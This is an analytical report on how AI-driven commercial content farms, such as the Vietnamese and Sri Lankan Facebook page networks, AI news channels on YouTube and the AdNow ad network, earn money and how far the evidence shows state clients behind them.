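# How Commercial AI Content Operations Become Infrastructure for State Influence Campaigns

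## What these operations are and how a state can come to use them

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics, abroad or at home, while hiding who is behind it. A state can pay a business to run one. InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a Chinese-owned agency in Manila, ran fake Facebook accounts for the Chinese embassy there, according to Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025). The accounts praised the embassy's posts, disparaged Western COVID vaccines and attacked the Philippines' alliance with the United States. Reuters reviewed an August 2023 contract for "guiding public opinion" on Facebook and X, and a Philippine senator had earlier produced a copy of a cheque from the embassy to the agency. InfinitUs has denied any "illicit digital activity", and China's foreign ministry says that Beijing does not interfere in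 other countries' affairs.

Reuters reported no use of AI at InfinitUs. *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded 'troll farm'* (Asia News Network, 2025) reports that Senator Francis Tolentino told a hearing that the agreement with the embassy provided for "keyboard warriors". Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, can now do much of what those people did. A commercial AI content operation is a business that earns money from content made largely with generative AI, or from the accounts, advertising or hosting that spread it. Many such businesses start with no political client and only try to attract clicks.

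### The five parts of the business

A content business of this kind has five parts: content production; the accounts and pages that post the content; the websites the posts link to, and the companies that host them; the traffic and the advertising income it brings; and an audience that follows and returns. All five existed before generative AI. In 2016, residents of Veles, a poor town of 45,000 in what is now North Macedonia, ran over a hundred websites that published US election stories, many of them false, and made a living from the advertising.

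Hughes and Waismel-Manor describe how Macedonian fake news sites worked in *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*. Hughes interviewed nine people on a field trip in 2018, and the pair paid $797 for the online course of Mirko Ceselkoski, a marketing teacher who had trained many of the site owners. Students learned to copy stories that were already doing well, using a $99-a-month tool that showed them the most shared ones. Pasting in American text also let people with little English publish in idiomatic American English. The goal was a Facebook page with 500,000 to a million followers. Ceselkoski told students to set the page up months ahead, post ordinary material on it and spend up to $10 a day on test advertisements. He recommended a mix of 80% truth and 20% "not truth" so that followers would trust the page.

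The money comes from advertisements sold by auction. When someone opens a web page with room for an advertisement, the site's selling agent offers the space to an exchange, which takes bids from advertisers' agents in the milliseconds before the page finishes loading. An advertising network, a company that places ads on many websites and shares the revenue with the sites' owners, may buy the space and resell it. With so many intermediaries, the advertiser often doesn't know where the ad ran. The Carter Center, working with the McCain Institute, found that ads from Amazon and Verizon ran in 2022 on sites that published election disinformation, health disinformation or conspiracy theories. The price also depends on where the user is. According to Truthmeter's *From Veles with clicks*, a click from an American user was worth four times a click from elsewhere when young Macedonians were writing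 about Hillary Clinton. That difference largely explains why they chose to write about her.

### What AI makes cheap and what it leaves scarce

Copying had already made content nearly free in Veles, but Google required sites in its advertising programme to publish original material. Trajche Arsov, the lawyer who launched the town's first US politics site, therefore hired American and British writers, and he told Truthmeter that a significant part of the earnings went to the Americans. Generative AI removes most of that expense. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) argue in *Slopaganda* that it also surpasses any earlier content farm in scale, scope and speed, though their argument is conceptual and not based on measurement.

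For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants. The fact-checkers and journalists had expected many deceptive deepfakes but saw few. AI instead made its users more efficient. They could produce one message in many languages and formats, and vary the wording enough to evade people and software looking for copies.

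Accounts are also getting cheaper to run. Groups in China, Iran and Israel have used open-weight models, which anyone can download and use outside the maker's control, to operate thousands of autonomous bots on social media, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026).

Influence operations that use AI still have trouble finding an audience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a research institute with papers, an index and the names of real experts who had never agreed to appear, but whose posts reached few people. Daepp and colleagues found the same limit in India, where social context decided whether content resonated or spread. InfinitUs tried to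 get around this limit by buying fake likes and follows for Ni Hao Manila, a news outlet it had set up to look Filipino-run, a former employee told Reuters. An analyst who looked at the outlet's TikTok channel noticed videos with hundreds of likes and no comments.

Campaigns seem to do better when they reach the readers of an existing outlet. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose operators used a think tank and invented journalists as cover while planting articles in established media. According to Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, the first it has placed in its high-impact range. Reaching readers does not necessarily persuade them, and DiResta's (2026) *Production, Persuasion, and Power* points out that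 whether such campaigns move public opinion is still an open question.

A state can generate articles itself at little cost. Pages with real followers, accounts that platforms have not yet removed, advertising contracts and hosting that stays up take time to build, so a state may prefer to buy them from a commercial operator.

### Conversion, and three relations between state and operator

Conversion is the point at which a business, or only some of its assets or staff, begins to serve a state's or political client's campaign. Truthmeter recounts how a Macedonian entrepreneur promised more visitors to the owners of a Facebook page called "Veterans for Trump" and, by the Washington Post's account, hijacked it. Arsov's brother then acquired the page. Arsov calls this a legal purchase; Facebook returned the page to its original owners. No state is known to have been involved, but a state's agent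 could have bought the page and its followers just as easily. Even when the client is clear, the date of a conversion can be hard to establish. The InfinitUs accounts that Reuters identified went online in autumn 2020, almost three years before the contract.

An operator may end up hired, co-opted or tolerated by the state. "Hired" means that the state or its intermediary pays the operator for the work, as the embassy paid InfinitUs. "Co-opted" means that the state takes over the direction of an existing operator through money, protection or pressure. "Tolerated" means that the state knows of the operator, benefits from it and leaves it alone, without a proven order or payment. Tolerance is hard to establish because the operator may go on working as before, so there may be no moment of conversion to find. Calling an operator tolerated requires evidence that officials knew about it, not only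 that they benefited from it.

The closest established scheme comes from research on hackers. *Cyber Mercenaries* (Maurer, 2018) sorts states' dealings with them into delegation, orchestration and sanctioning. Two reviews of the book, *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018) and *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), explain the differences. Under delegation, the state keeps effective control of whoever does the task, as the US military does with contractors it screens, monitors and can punish. Under orchestration, the state gives money or logistical help to a group that already shares its goals, as Iran did with students who had previously hacked on their own. Under sanctioning, which is unrelated to economic sanctions, the state tolerates the hackers' activity. Maurer's main example is Russia, which leaves hackers alone as long as their victims are abroad. He treats the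 three categories as parts of a continuum along which a state can move. In his account, China moved from sanctioning under Jiang Zemin to orchestration under Hu Jintao, then to delegation under Xi Jinping.

Hiring resembles Maurer's category of delegation, tolerating resembles sanctioning, and co-opting overlaps with orchestration, but only tolerating and sanctioning match closely. Maurer writes about hacking and treats unauthorised access to someone else's system as a necessary condition of cyber power. Running a fake Facebook account violates the platform's rules but does not require unauthorised access, so his categories apply to influence work only by analogy.

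Delegation also takes more than a contract and payment, because agents have interests of their own. The embassy received progress reports from InfinitUs, yet the firm gave one of its invented Filipinos a stock photograph on sale as a "handsome Asian man", and three of its profiles posted almost identical reviews of the same businesses. An agency that earns its fee by filing reports has little reason to make the accounts convincing. Orchestration assumes that the state and the intermediary share a cause. A clickbait publisher may have no cause, and the useful question there is how the state influenced the publisher.

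### The Macedonian precedent

Hillary Clinton publicly suggested that the owners of the Veles sites may have been working with Russia, CNN reported. The most thorough investigation, *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018) by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and its partners, identified no campaign or party that paid for the sites. It also overturned the popular story that apolitical teenagers ran them, and found that American partisans were involved as business partners and hired writers. Arsov and his brother registered the first site in September 2015. In 2016 Arsov began working with Ben Goldman and Paris Wade, the founders of a partisan US site called Liberty Writers News. Wade wrote more than 40 articles for him, and Wade's brother wrote at least 670.

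The reporters' only evidence suggesting a Russian link was that Anna Bogacheva left Macedonia by land in June 2015, three months before the Arsovs registered their site. US prosecutors later indicted her over her work for the Internet Research Agency, Russia's "troll factory". The reporters found nothing connecting her to the sites, and Arsov denies any link to Russia. Hughes and Waismel-Manor nonetheless cite OCCRP for the claim that a Russian nationalist assisted Arsov, which goes beyond what OCCRP reported.

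Their own fieldwork suggests that the operators were motivated by money. Ceselkoski told them that his students had tried advertisements against both candidates and found that those against Clinton spread further and earned more. Three operators put their extra income at around €1,000 a month. The two researchers concede that the Internet Research Agency could have steered the operators without their knowledge, and interviews cannot rule that out. However, no payment from a state has come to light.

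The trade has continued since the scandal, on a smaller scale and now with AI. Truthmeter reports that in 2024 Forbes identified 67 Facebook pages posing as American, with more than nine million followers in total and a lot of AI-made content, and traced 33 of them to North Macedonia. Meta removed the pages after Forbes asked about them.

### Grades of evidence

Attribution is the evidence that ties an operation to a person, company or state, graded by strength. There are four grades, and a single case often mixes them, with strong evidence of who ran the accounts but weak evidence of who paid.

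Court and sanctions documents rank highest as evidence because officials put their names to specific claims about specific people, and the accused can respond in court. These documents can also reveal arrangements hidden from outsiders. Mannan draws on a US criminal complaint about Chosun Expo, which sold programming work to ordinary customers while serving as a front for the North Korean government. But a complaint is only an accusation, and a sanctions notice may give a government's conclusion without the intelligence behind it.

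Leaked files (contracts, invoices, internal reports) are the best source on payment. But someone can forge them or release only some of them, and contractors exaggerate when they write to clients. Reuters handled these problems well in the InfinitUs case by matching the firm's reports against live Facebook accounts, interviewing two former employees, and getting Meta to confirm that the accounts broke its rules.

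Technical traces include domain registrations, shared servers, login locations and an AI company's records of what its users typed. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examined the digital infrastructure of BlackCore, an Israeli influence-for-hire company, and uncovered a training programme for government employees in Angola that included a supervised influence operation. Technical traces usually lead to a machine or a company rather than a government, and as Mannan notes, tracing an attack to a server in some country does not by itself suggest that the state was involved.

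Content alone is the weakest grade of evidence. It suggests payment only if an unpaid operator would have been unlikely to publish it, and unpaid operators publish a great deal that suits states. Several of Arsov's early stories were favourable to Russia. He told OCCRP that he used them because they were readily available, which is quite plausible for a man filling a website and hard to disprove. In 2026 X traced 31 accounts that posted AI-generated videos during the US-Israel-Iran conflict to one man in Pakistan. NDTV's *X Exposes Pakistan Man Using 31 Accounts To Post AI Videos* quotes the X executive Nikita Bier's reply when asked whether someone was paying for propaganda: "It's just broke people trying to scalp creator rev share", meaning the platform's payments to popular accounts. He put the share of such cases at 99%. That is an executive's remark and not a count, but X can see who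 collects the payments.

Content is better evidence of motive when it would not earn advertising money. In November 2024, InfinitUs profiles flooded the Facebook page of Robert Ace Barbers, a Philippine congressman who backed a law on maritime claims, with comments. Such comments earn no advertising money, so a political motive is the natural explanation, but the comments alone could not show whose motive it was.

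A campaign's message can suggest the wrong client, as happened in Romania. Before the first round of the presidential election in November 2024, influencers posted videos about the qualities of a good president. CSAT, the country's Supreme Council of National Defence, counted about 130 TikTok accounts using the same hashtags, most without a paid-content label. The videos favoured Călin Georgescu, a Kremlin-friendly ultranationalist who won the round, and Romanian intelligence saw striking similarities to a Russian campaign in Ukraine, VSquare reported. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) then summarised findings by the Romanian outlet Snoop.ro that the centre-right National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for the campaign. The party's agency had chosen one hashtag, but a different one appeared on FameUp, the platform used for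 the campaign, according to IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*. Georgescu's supporters then took up the new hashtag. The agency said it would file a criminal complaint over the possible diversion of its campaign. These reports date from the weeks after the vote and do not establish who changed the hashtag. They also do not rule out Russian involvement, since Romania's intelligence services gave the Constitutional Court evidence of Russian interference before it annulled the election.

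## Ad-funded fake news networks on Facebook and YouTube

Some of the largest commercial AI content operations publish a great deal about politics but have no proven state client. They earn money from advertising, as the Veles sites did in 2016, and from the payments that platforms now make to popular accounts. This makes them the baseline for judging cases where state funding is found. Their content alone can't rule out a state client, though, because an operator who secretly took a state's money might keep posting much the same things.

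### Facebook pages run from Vietnam

*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel et al., 2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam and aimed at readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. The operators had published 355,296 posts since 2025, including 3,919 on a single day in May 2026. The median page had 11,000 followers. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or roughly 270 per post.

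The posts cover politics, celebrities and sport. The researchers checked 5,894 of them, all from pages with Canadian news, and judged 54% false or unsupported. Posts typically combined a real topic with an invented quotation or statistic. A La Presse Canadienne story in Le Journal de Joliette described all 355,000 posts as fake news, which goes further than the study does.

The operators of these pages earn money from a post only when readers leave Facebook for an outside website. *Polarisatie als verdienmodel* ("Polarisation as a business model") by Justice for Prosperity, a Dutch foundation that investigates online manipulation, describes how this works. The operator starts a page that looks like ordinary news, sport or show business, sometimes buys its first followers, and posts neutral material. Later posts are about asylum seekers or politicians, and nearly all of them end with a line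 such as "read on in the comments". The link in the comments opens a website full of advertisements, and each visit lets the site's owner sell advertising space through Google AdSense or another advertising network. Readers who comment on or share the post spread it to their friends at no cost to the operator.

The money therefore comes from ordinary advertisers, most of whom don't know they are funding these networks. Lavigne and colleagues found Canadian public bodies and companies among them, whose ads had reached the network through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges. Nobody outside the advertising companies knows how much the operators earn. Justice for Prosperity says that a sound estimate would require bidding data from the ad auctions, and argues that the profit margin matters more than the total. AI produces the text and pictures for almost nothing, so nearly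 all the revenue is profit.

The links are also the best clue to who runs which pages. Justice for Prosperity sorted 251 Facebook pages aimed at Dutch readers by the website each one linked to. Thirty pages with different names and designs linked to one address, and eighteen others shared a second. In all, 203 pages fell into 15 networks, each probably with a single owner. Of the 251 pages, 85% had at least one manager abroad, most often in Vietnam. The clearest Dutch exception was a young couple in Groningen who ran 21 pages with 620,000 followers, almost entirely by automation. They described their sites to Justice for Prosperity as news and entertainment platforms and denied intending to polarise or spread disinformation.

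BeeUp, a company in Hanoi, is the Vietnamese operator that reporters have identified most clearly. In November 2026, Belgian and Dutch fact-checkers exposed more than 750 pages aimed at their two countries, many of which BeeUp appears to run. According to *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) by Lead Stories, a fact-checking site that contributed to the investigation, the pages had produced almost a million posts in two years. Some posts falsely announced the deaths of the Dutch king and the cyclist Eddy Merckx. Others contained fictional family stories or soap-opera gossip, and only some dealt with politics. BeeUp's chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, agreed to speak to the journalists on camera, which Lead Stories calls a world first. Earlier in the year, when BeeUp was causing a stir in Sweden, Phương Linh's *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'* (2026) had put the company's holdings at 1,700 fan pages with 10 million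 followers.

Fact-checkers have found similar pages aimed at Poland, Hungary, Australia and Canada, and Lead Stories has counted at least 300 aimed at Americans. Lead Stories leaves open whether one network or several similar ones are responsible. The pages' reach varies widely. Indicator, which covers digital deception, describes an operation with hundreds of such pages, one of which drew 36 million views in four days with a single false rumour about a basketball star's widow.

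### Facebook's payments and the Sri Lankan network

Operators on Facebook no longer need a website, because Facebook pays them directly for popular posts. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that these payments reached nearly $3 billion in 2025, up 35% on the year before and the highest ever. About 60% went to short videos (reels), and the rest to photos, text posts and Stories. Around 16.2 million accounts shared the money, according to ABC News Verify, a team at Australia's public broadcaster, cited in EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*. That is an average of less than $190 each, though this average is a poor guide to what the top accounts earned.

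Even small sums attract some operators. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes a Hindi-language tutorial in which an instructor scrolls through AI pictures of starving people and says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes. He recommends pages with American traffic because each view earns more. The same incentive led young Macedonians to write about Hillary Clinton.

Facebook's main payment scheme, Content Monetization, is open by invitation only, and Meta's rules forbid payment for misinformation, but the rules have little effect in practice. According to the Social Science Research Council's notice of the study, *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers* examined 290 pages that Meta's fact-checking partners had each corrected at least ten times. Meta had invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks into the scheme.

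The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a network in Sri Lanka built around this scheme. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups with a combined audience of 1.6 million. Most used British patriotic slogans, and some listed made-up British addresses. More than 90% carried material about migration to Britain, nearly all of it hostile. The ten most viewed posts had 45 million views in total. An AI-generated picture of soldiers at the Cliffs of Dover, captioned with a question about whether the army should secure the borders, got 123,000 likes. The pages also published a false report that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had resigned.

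The 90% figure partly reflects how ISD searched. Its analysts found the first pages while monitoring hate speech against migrants and then followed the connections from page to page, so they were less likely to find anything the same people ran on harmless subjects.

The connections led to an online academy that taught people how to make money on Facebook and showed pages from the network in its videos. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* identifies its operator as Geeth Sooriyapura. He told the Bureau that he targets "old people … because they are the ones who don't like immigrants". His lessons explain how to choose a country with many active Facebook users, make a page look local, and use ChatGPT and Grok to make posts. He teaches that political subjects go viral fastest and claims that AI-made reels do so up to ten times faster than other content.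 ISD reports that on the day of a large anti-migrant rally in London in September 2025, the operator asked his collaborators on the "UK pages" how far their posts had reached.

His income appears to have come from Meta, through Content Monetization, and from people who paid for the training. The evidence for the Meta income is indirect, consisting of his lessons on how to collect the money and the Bureau's finding, reported by DeSmog, that the Facebook pages were funding a lavish lifestyle. Under Meta's policy, inflammatory content about immigration may earn less, but ISD judged the enforcement poor. The operators also paid to run advertisements on Meta's platforms from 56 of the pages, including some political ones that appeared to break Meta's rules.

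ISD concluded that the motive was commercial, partly because some pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration. After the American-Israeli war on Iran pushed up energy prices, DeSmog found 13 similar pages and groups filling British feeds with AI pictures about producing more fuel at home. At least four had managers in Sri Lanka, and one had appeared on screen in a tutorial by Sooriyapura, who denied responsibility for the accounts. DeSmog describes no payment from the oil industry or anyone else with a political interest, although fossil fuel interests were lobbying for more North Sea drilling at the time. Some of the posts did not clearly favour drilling, and a petrol price shock is an obvious thing to post about if anger earns money.

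### Twenty-six YouTube channels

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, studied 26 YouTube channels in English and Russian that imitate news programmes. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, by Iryna Adam and Eto Buziashvili, dates the network's activity from the summer of 2025. By March 2026 the channels had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views.

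The second number, a lifetime view total, may considerably overstate the audience for the AI videos. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the views. Several channels are years older than the network, the oldest dating from 2007, and the researchers think someone may have turned them into content farms in 2025. The total includes views of whatever those channels showed before then.

The operators use AI for nearly all of the production. A language model writes the script and the description, and on at least one channel the operators forgot to delete the model's suggestions for further edits. A synthetic voice reads most of the scripts, and five channels show an AI-generated presenter behind a news desk. Image generators make the thumbnails and banners, some of which have garbled lettering. The operators then reuse the videos. Two channels with different names displayed the same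 thumbnails, and some videos on one still carried the other's branding.

Much of what the videos report is true, but they follow summaries of real negotiations and unrest with an invented event in the same tone. In January 2026 a channel called Expert News announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine, which never happened. Other videos reported strikes on military infrastructure in the Polish city of Rzeszów without any credible source.

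Several channels changed subject together. In the summer and autumn of 2025 they concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan and rarely covered Ukraine or American foreign policy. By winter they had switched from the Caucasus to Ukraine and the United States, and some later moved on to unrest in Iran and its tensions with Washington. Eight channels also stopped posting at the same time and resumed together. This timing is good evidence of common control but much weaker evidence of motive. DFRLab considers the pattern consistent with an operator testing which subjects draw the most viewers, and each subject was in the news when the channels took it up. However, a client ordering these changes would produce the same pattern, and all these subjects interest Moscow as well as Russian-speaking viewers.

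DFRLab could not establish whether the channels earned anything, because it could not determine whether they belonged to YouTube's Partner Program, whose members receive a share of advertising revenue. Advertisements ran on the videos, so YouTube treated them as suitable for advertising, but it is unclear who received the money. DFRLab named no operator, company or state behind the channels, and the evidence in this case consists only of technical traces and content.

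When channels use AI presenters, reporters also lose a source of leads, because there is no host to track down and question. CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, investigated YouTube channels with supposedly Canadian hosts and tens of millions of views, and tracked down the people on screen. One of them said that "guys from the Netherlands" had hired him and handed over contacts and scripts, a journalist on the investigation told BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York. Three others were Americans, including a voice actor in Indiana who said he had not known he was part of a misinformation campaign.

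### Testing for a state client

A consistent political line is the first thing to look for, and the Vietnamese pages do not seem to have one. Lavigne and colleagues found that the operators used one story template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. According to Le Journal de Joliette, the team concluded that the motive was money, not politics.

The Dutch pages look more partisan. Justice for Prosperity used an AI model, checked against human-labelled samples, to classify 15,526 posts from one week. About 88% of those with a clear political slant leaned right, as did all 15 networks. This does not by itself show an influence campaign. Posts about asylum or politics drew more than forty comments on average, while posts about Dutch show business drew fewer than eight, so an operator who knew nothing about the Netherlands would arrive at the same slant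 by repeating whatever drew the most comments.

The foundation followed this over time on one page from the Groningen couple's network. In October 2023 it was a humour and lifestyle page with no political posts. In October 2025, the month of the general election, more than half of its posts were political or polarising. Political posts brought 3.4 times as much interaction as others, and the owners reposted more than 2,300 of their 10,171 posts word for word. The gradual change and the reposting suggest that the owners were responding to their engagement figures, although a client who appeared before the election could also explain the rise.

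The lack of a consistent political line is only weak evidence against state involvement, since a state may simply want to stir up trouble. In *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*, an AFP report in The Star on pages run from Vietnam, Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne says disinformation is often meant "to destabilise communities" and not to help one party. Pauline Hanson's One Nation, a far-right party the pages had invented stories about, called them "a clear case of foreign interference", but AFP could not verify who was behind the pages.

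Advertising income doesn't settle the question either. It explains why someone would publish the material even if no client paid them, but a publisher can collect both advertising money and a client's fee for the same post. Justice for Prosperity concludes that no foreign state is behind the Dutch pages, but says more cautiously that making money "seems" to be the only motive. It also collected the advertising accounts, registration details and hosting data of 67 websites but left them out of its final analysis. Those records could show who collects the advertising money, but probably not whether a client paid a fee, which would go through a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet.

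The Vietnamese government runs its own online influence operations, but the fake news pages run from Vietnam don't appear to be part of them. Global Voices' *How Vietnam’s state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023) describes Force 47, a state unit of around 10,000 members who defend the government online, harass its critics and campaign for Facebook to suspend critics' pages. False reports of Belgian celebrities' deaths serve none of those purposes. Officials may well know about BeeUp, since the Vietnamese business press has written about it, but calling the company "tolerated", as this report defines the term, would also require some benefit to the state, and none is apparent. A Vietnamese law that came into force in March 2026 also requires companies to label AI-generated content.

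Some political networks with Vietnamese links have a political owner. In *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive 'BL' Network, It's Not Working* (2019), Snopes investigated The BL, an outlet that backed Donald Trump through a large set of Facebook groups with fake profiles as administrators. Snopes identified it as the English-language edition of Epoch Times Vietnam, a media organisation with a cause. The findings concern the outlet and not a government, but they are a reason not to assume that every such network run from Vietnam is only after clicks.

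Praise for a politician is also poor evidence that a page has a political client. UK Defence Journal examined BritNews Uncut, a Facebook page with managers in Vietnam. The page had published dozens of viral posts praising Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, and had run undeclared political advertisements. The journal found no suggestion that Farage or his party directed the page, which sent readers to websites of invented celebrity and political stories, as such pages usually do.

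A commercial motive is the better explanation for all three networks, though the evidence is uneven. It is strongest for the Sri Lankan network, whose operator taught the method and told reporters whom he was targeting. For the Vietnamese pages, the evidence is the visible advertising and the interchangeable politicians. For the YouTube channels, a commercial motive is only a reasonable inference, because their operators and income are unknown.

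### What a political buyer would get

For a state that wanted to buy a ready-made audience, the most useful feature of these networks would be that the owner of a Facebook page or group can change its name and subject and keep its followers. Justice for Prosperity found that "Nieuws & Verhalen" ("News & Stories") had once been "Xtylo jam shahrukh 6691". In the Sri Lankan network, a Mexican church's page suddenly began to post AI-generated material against migrants. The Star describes pages with names like "Swimming Secrets" that began in mid-2025 as fan pages for Australian athletes, and several of these accounts later posted only about national politics. The practice is older than generative AI content. Poynter (2022) found that a Facebook group called "Ukraine Vs Russia" had previously had a Vietnamese name and served people who bought and sold video game accounts.

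Renaming an existing page saves a buyer the months of harmless posting that Ceselkoski recommended to his students in Veles. It works less well when the page's followers have no connection to the new subject. Worshippers at a Mexican church are unlikely to care about British border policy, and someone who joined a group to trade game accounts may never read a post about the war. The Australian sports pages were a better base for a political campaign because their followers already lived in, or cared about, the target country. The Vietnamese operators created and renamed their pages in batches, which helped Lavigne and colleagues establish that the pages belonged together, so someone who bought several would risk losing them all at once.

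The templates would also save a political client work. An operator who can replace one politician's name with another's can change sides in an afternoon, and AI can produce the variants in several languages. The YouTube channels switched topics together, which suggests that one person can move a whole set of them to a new conflict. The operators already do this to follow the news, and a state would want roughly the same ability when a crisis breaks out.

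Their posts also reach people with political influence. Two Reform UK politicians shared posts from the Sri Lankan network, and the Dutch group Defend United shared posts about asylum centres from a foreign account named La Thinh Thanh. The foundation Justice for Prosperity compares this with Russian material that appeared local because it travelled through Germany and other countries before reaching Dutch voters. The comparison applies only to the route, since the foundation found no Russian involvement in the asylum posts.

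These assets are easily lost, however. Meta removed 13 of the Australian pages after AFP asked about them, and Facebook took down the pages DeSmog had identified, although similar ones soon appeared. Some of the pages may never have belonged to the seller. A business told DeSmog that someone had hacked its Facebook page and turned it into "Lovely UK", one of the pages that posted demands for more British oil.

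ISD's *Conspiracy Clickbait* (2022), a study of a network linked to people in Vietnam, reports a lucrative black market in second-hand Facebook pages and groups. The network appeared to be using QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, to build an audience of real Americans. A state's agent could buy pages on that market, but none of these investigations documents a state buying pages or hiring their operators. Reset.Tech's *Come for the memes, stay for the Russian propaganda* (2023) describes Facebook pages in Francophone Africa that mix entertainment with Russian propaganda. These could be entertainment pages that propagandists took over, or pages that propagandists started themselves with jokes to win followers. Facebook publishes a page's earlier names, its managers' countries and some details of ownership, but not sale prices or clients. To prove a purchase, a reporter would need a contract,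 a payment record or a seller willing to talk.

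## AdNow, an advertising network active in Romania

AdNow is an advertising network that places promotions for miracle cures and get-rich-quick schemes on news sites. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, obtained documents about its payments from the Romanian Tax Office. *Investigation shows Russian money channeled to Romanian media and conspiracy theorists* (Ernst, 2024) reports that the network paid at least €2 million between 2016 and 2024 to Romanian media and influencers that spread conspiracy theories and far-right content. The payment records establish that AdNow paid the sites, but not whether it was just buying advertising space or whether somebody in the Russian state helped decide who got the money.

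### From United Russia to Fazze

Yulia Serebryanskaya founded AdNow in 2014. The Insider's *Advertising network AdNow collects Romanian users’ data via scam ads* (2026) reports that she had worked in the public relations department of United Russia, Russia's ruling party, and on the presidential campaigns of Vladimir Putin and Dmitry Medvedev. Romania Insider's *Călin Georgescu’s campaign for Romanian presidency supported by pandemic-era Russian disinformation network* (2024) summarises a Financial Times investigation that describes similar backgrounds for several people behind AdNow, most of them in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk. The article dates their campaign work to 2014 and 2018, but 2014 must be a mistake, because Russia held no presidential election that year. AdNow formally operates through a Bulgarian company, Renodo Media, but Snoop found that people in Russia had overseen its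 employees for years.

In 2021 Fazze, an agency affiliated with AdNow, offered European bloggers money to spread false claims about the dangers of Western COVID vaccines to their audiences. Meta later removed accounts linked to Fazze. The campaign took place before generative AI was in wide use and sought to reach people through real bloggers.

Fazze looks more like work for a political client than any other part of AdNow's history. A blogger's warning about a vaccine doesn't sell a network's advertising space, so whoever paid for it probably had another reason. The Insider does not name a client. A Russian state body is an obvious candidate, since Russia was promoting its own vaccine at the time, but a private company with a stake in that vaccine would have had the same motive.

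### How a native advertising network works

Native advertisements imitate the page around them. On a news site they usually appear as a row of pictures and headlines beneath the article, where readers easily mistake them for links to other stories. *The Kremlin's Digital Pirates* (Ilie, 2026), Snoop's main investigation of AdNow, reports that the network's advertisements appear there on the websites of the Romanian television stations România TV (RTV) and Realitatea TV.

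The owner of a site joins a network by copying a few lines of the network's code into the site's pages. Whenever someone opens an article, their browser runs the code and contacts the network's servers. The servers choose advertisements for that reader and send back the headlines and pictures that fill the slot. The advertiser usually pays for each click. The network keeps part of the payment and owes the rest to the site's owner, who invoices for it. Infoblox, a security company that studied a different network, PropellerAds, compares the network's role to that of a post office, which delivers advertisements to the right publishers' websites. PropellerAds also buys visitors from other networks and resells them, so several companies may stand between an advertiser and the site where the advertisement runs.

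The same code collects information about readers. A tracking pixel, an invisible image or piece of code, makes the browser report which page is open, along with an identifier stored in the browser on an earlier visit. Over time the network can tell, for example, that one browser has opened six articles about suppressed cancer treatments and two about astrology. Ilie found that AdNow's data covered readers' psychological profiles, political leanings and interest in conspiracy theories. A network can only infer such traits from behaviour, but rough inferences are enough for selling dubious medicine. Someone who reads about suppressed cures and then clicks on an advertisement for a miracle diabetes remedy is a much better prospect than the average reader.

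Ilie reports that advertisements on conspiratorial and extremist platforms are among the most valuable to the network. Some of these pages fall under IAB25-5, the industry's category code for hate content. The journalist Andrei Georgescu (not the presidential candidate) draws attention to the code in *Investigație Snoop* (2026), a HotNews summary of Snoop's findings.

A network with this much information can fund many outlets without owning any of them. It decides which sites to accept, and because AdNow's advertising system is separate from Google's, a site that Google rejects can still earn money there. The network can also influence what the sites publish by changing how much it pays per click. An owner who notices that an article about vaccines earns three times as much as one about roadworks will commission more articles about vaccines. Nobody has to give an instruction, so the owner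 can truthfully deny receiving one. The price of American clicks influenced what the Veles sites published in the same way.

For a state, such an arrangement would have advantages over buying outlets, because the sites belong to local people who publish in their own language, and losing any one of them hardly matters. But payments give the state only rough control over what the sites publish. They can reward a subject, such as vaccines or the war, but they can't easily favor a particular candidate, and a site owner who finds that an attack on Moscow gets more clicks is free to publish one. The pattern of payments is also poor evidence of intent, because a network that only wanted to sell fake medicine would pay most for the same credulous readers.

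### What AdNow paid, and where the money came from

The €2 million that Snoop traced to AdNow over nine years averages about €220,000 a year. Romania's media market had revenues of more than €1 billion in 2024, according to the Reuters Institute's *Romania* (2025). The country's political parties spent over €40 million on media that year, the Euromedia Ownership Monitor reports, or twenty times the nine-year AdNow sum.

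Snoop's later figures are smaller still. From August 2022 to December 2025, Romanian companies billed AdNow 1,913,334 lei (about $420,000), or roughly $10,000 a month for all of them together. The two totals can't be added together or used to show that payments fell, because their periods overlap and they may not cover the same recipients, since the first includes influencers.

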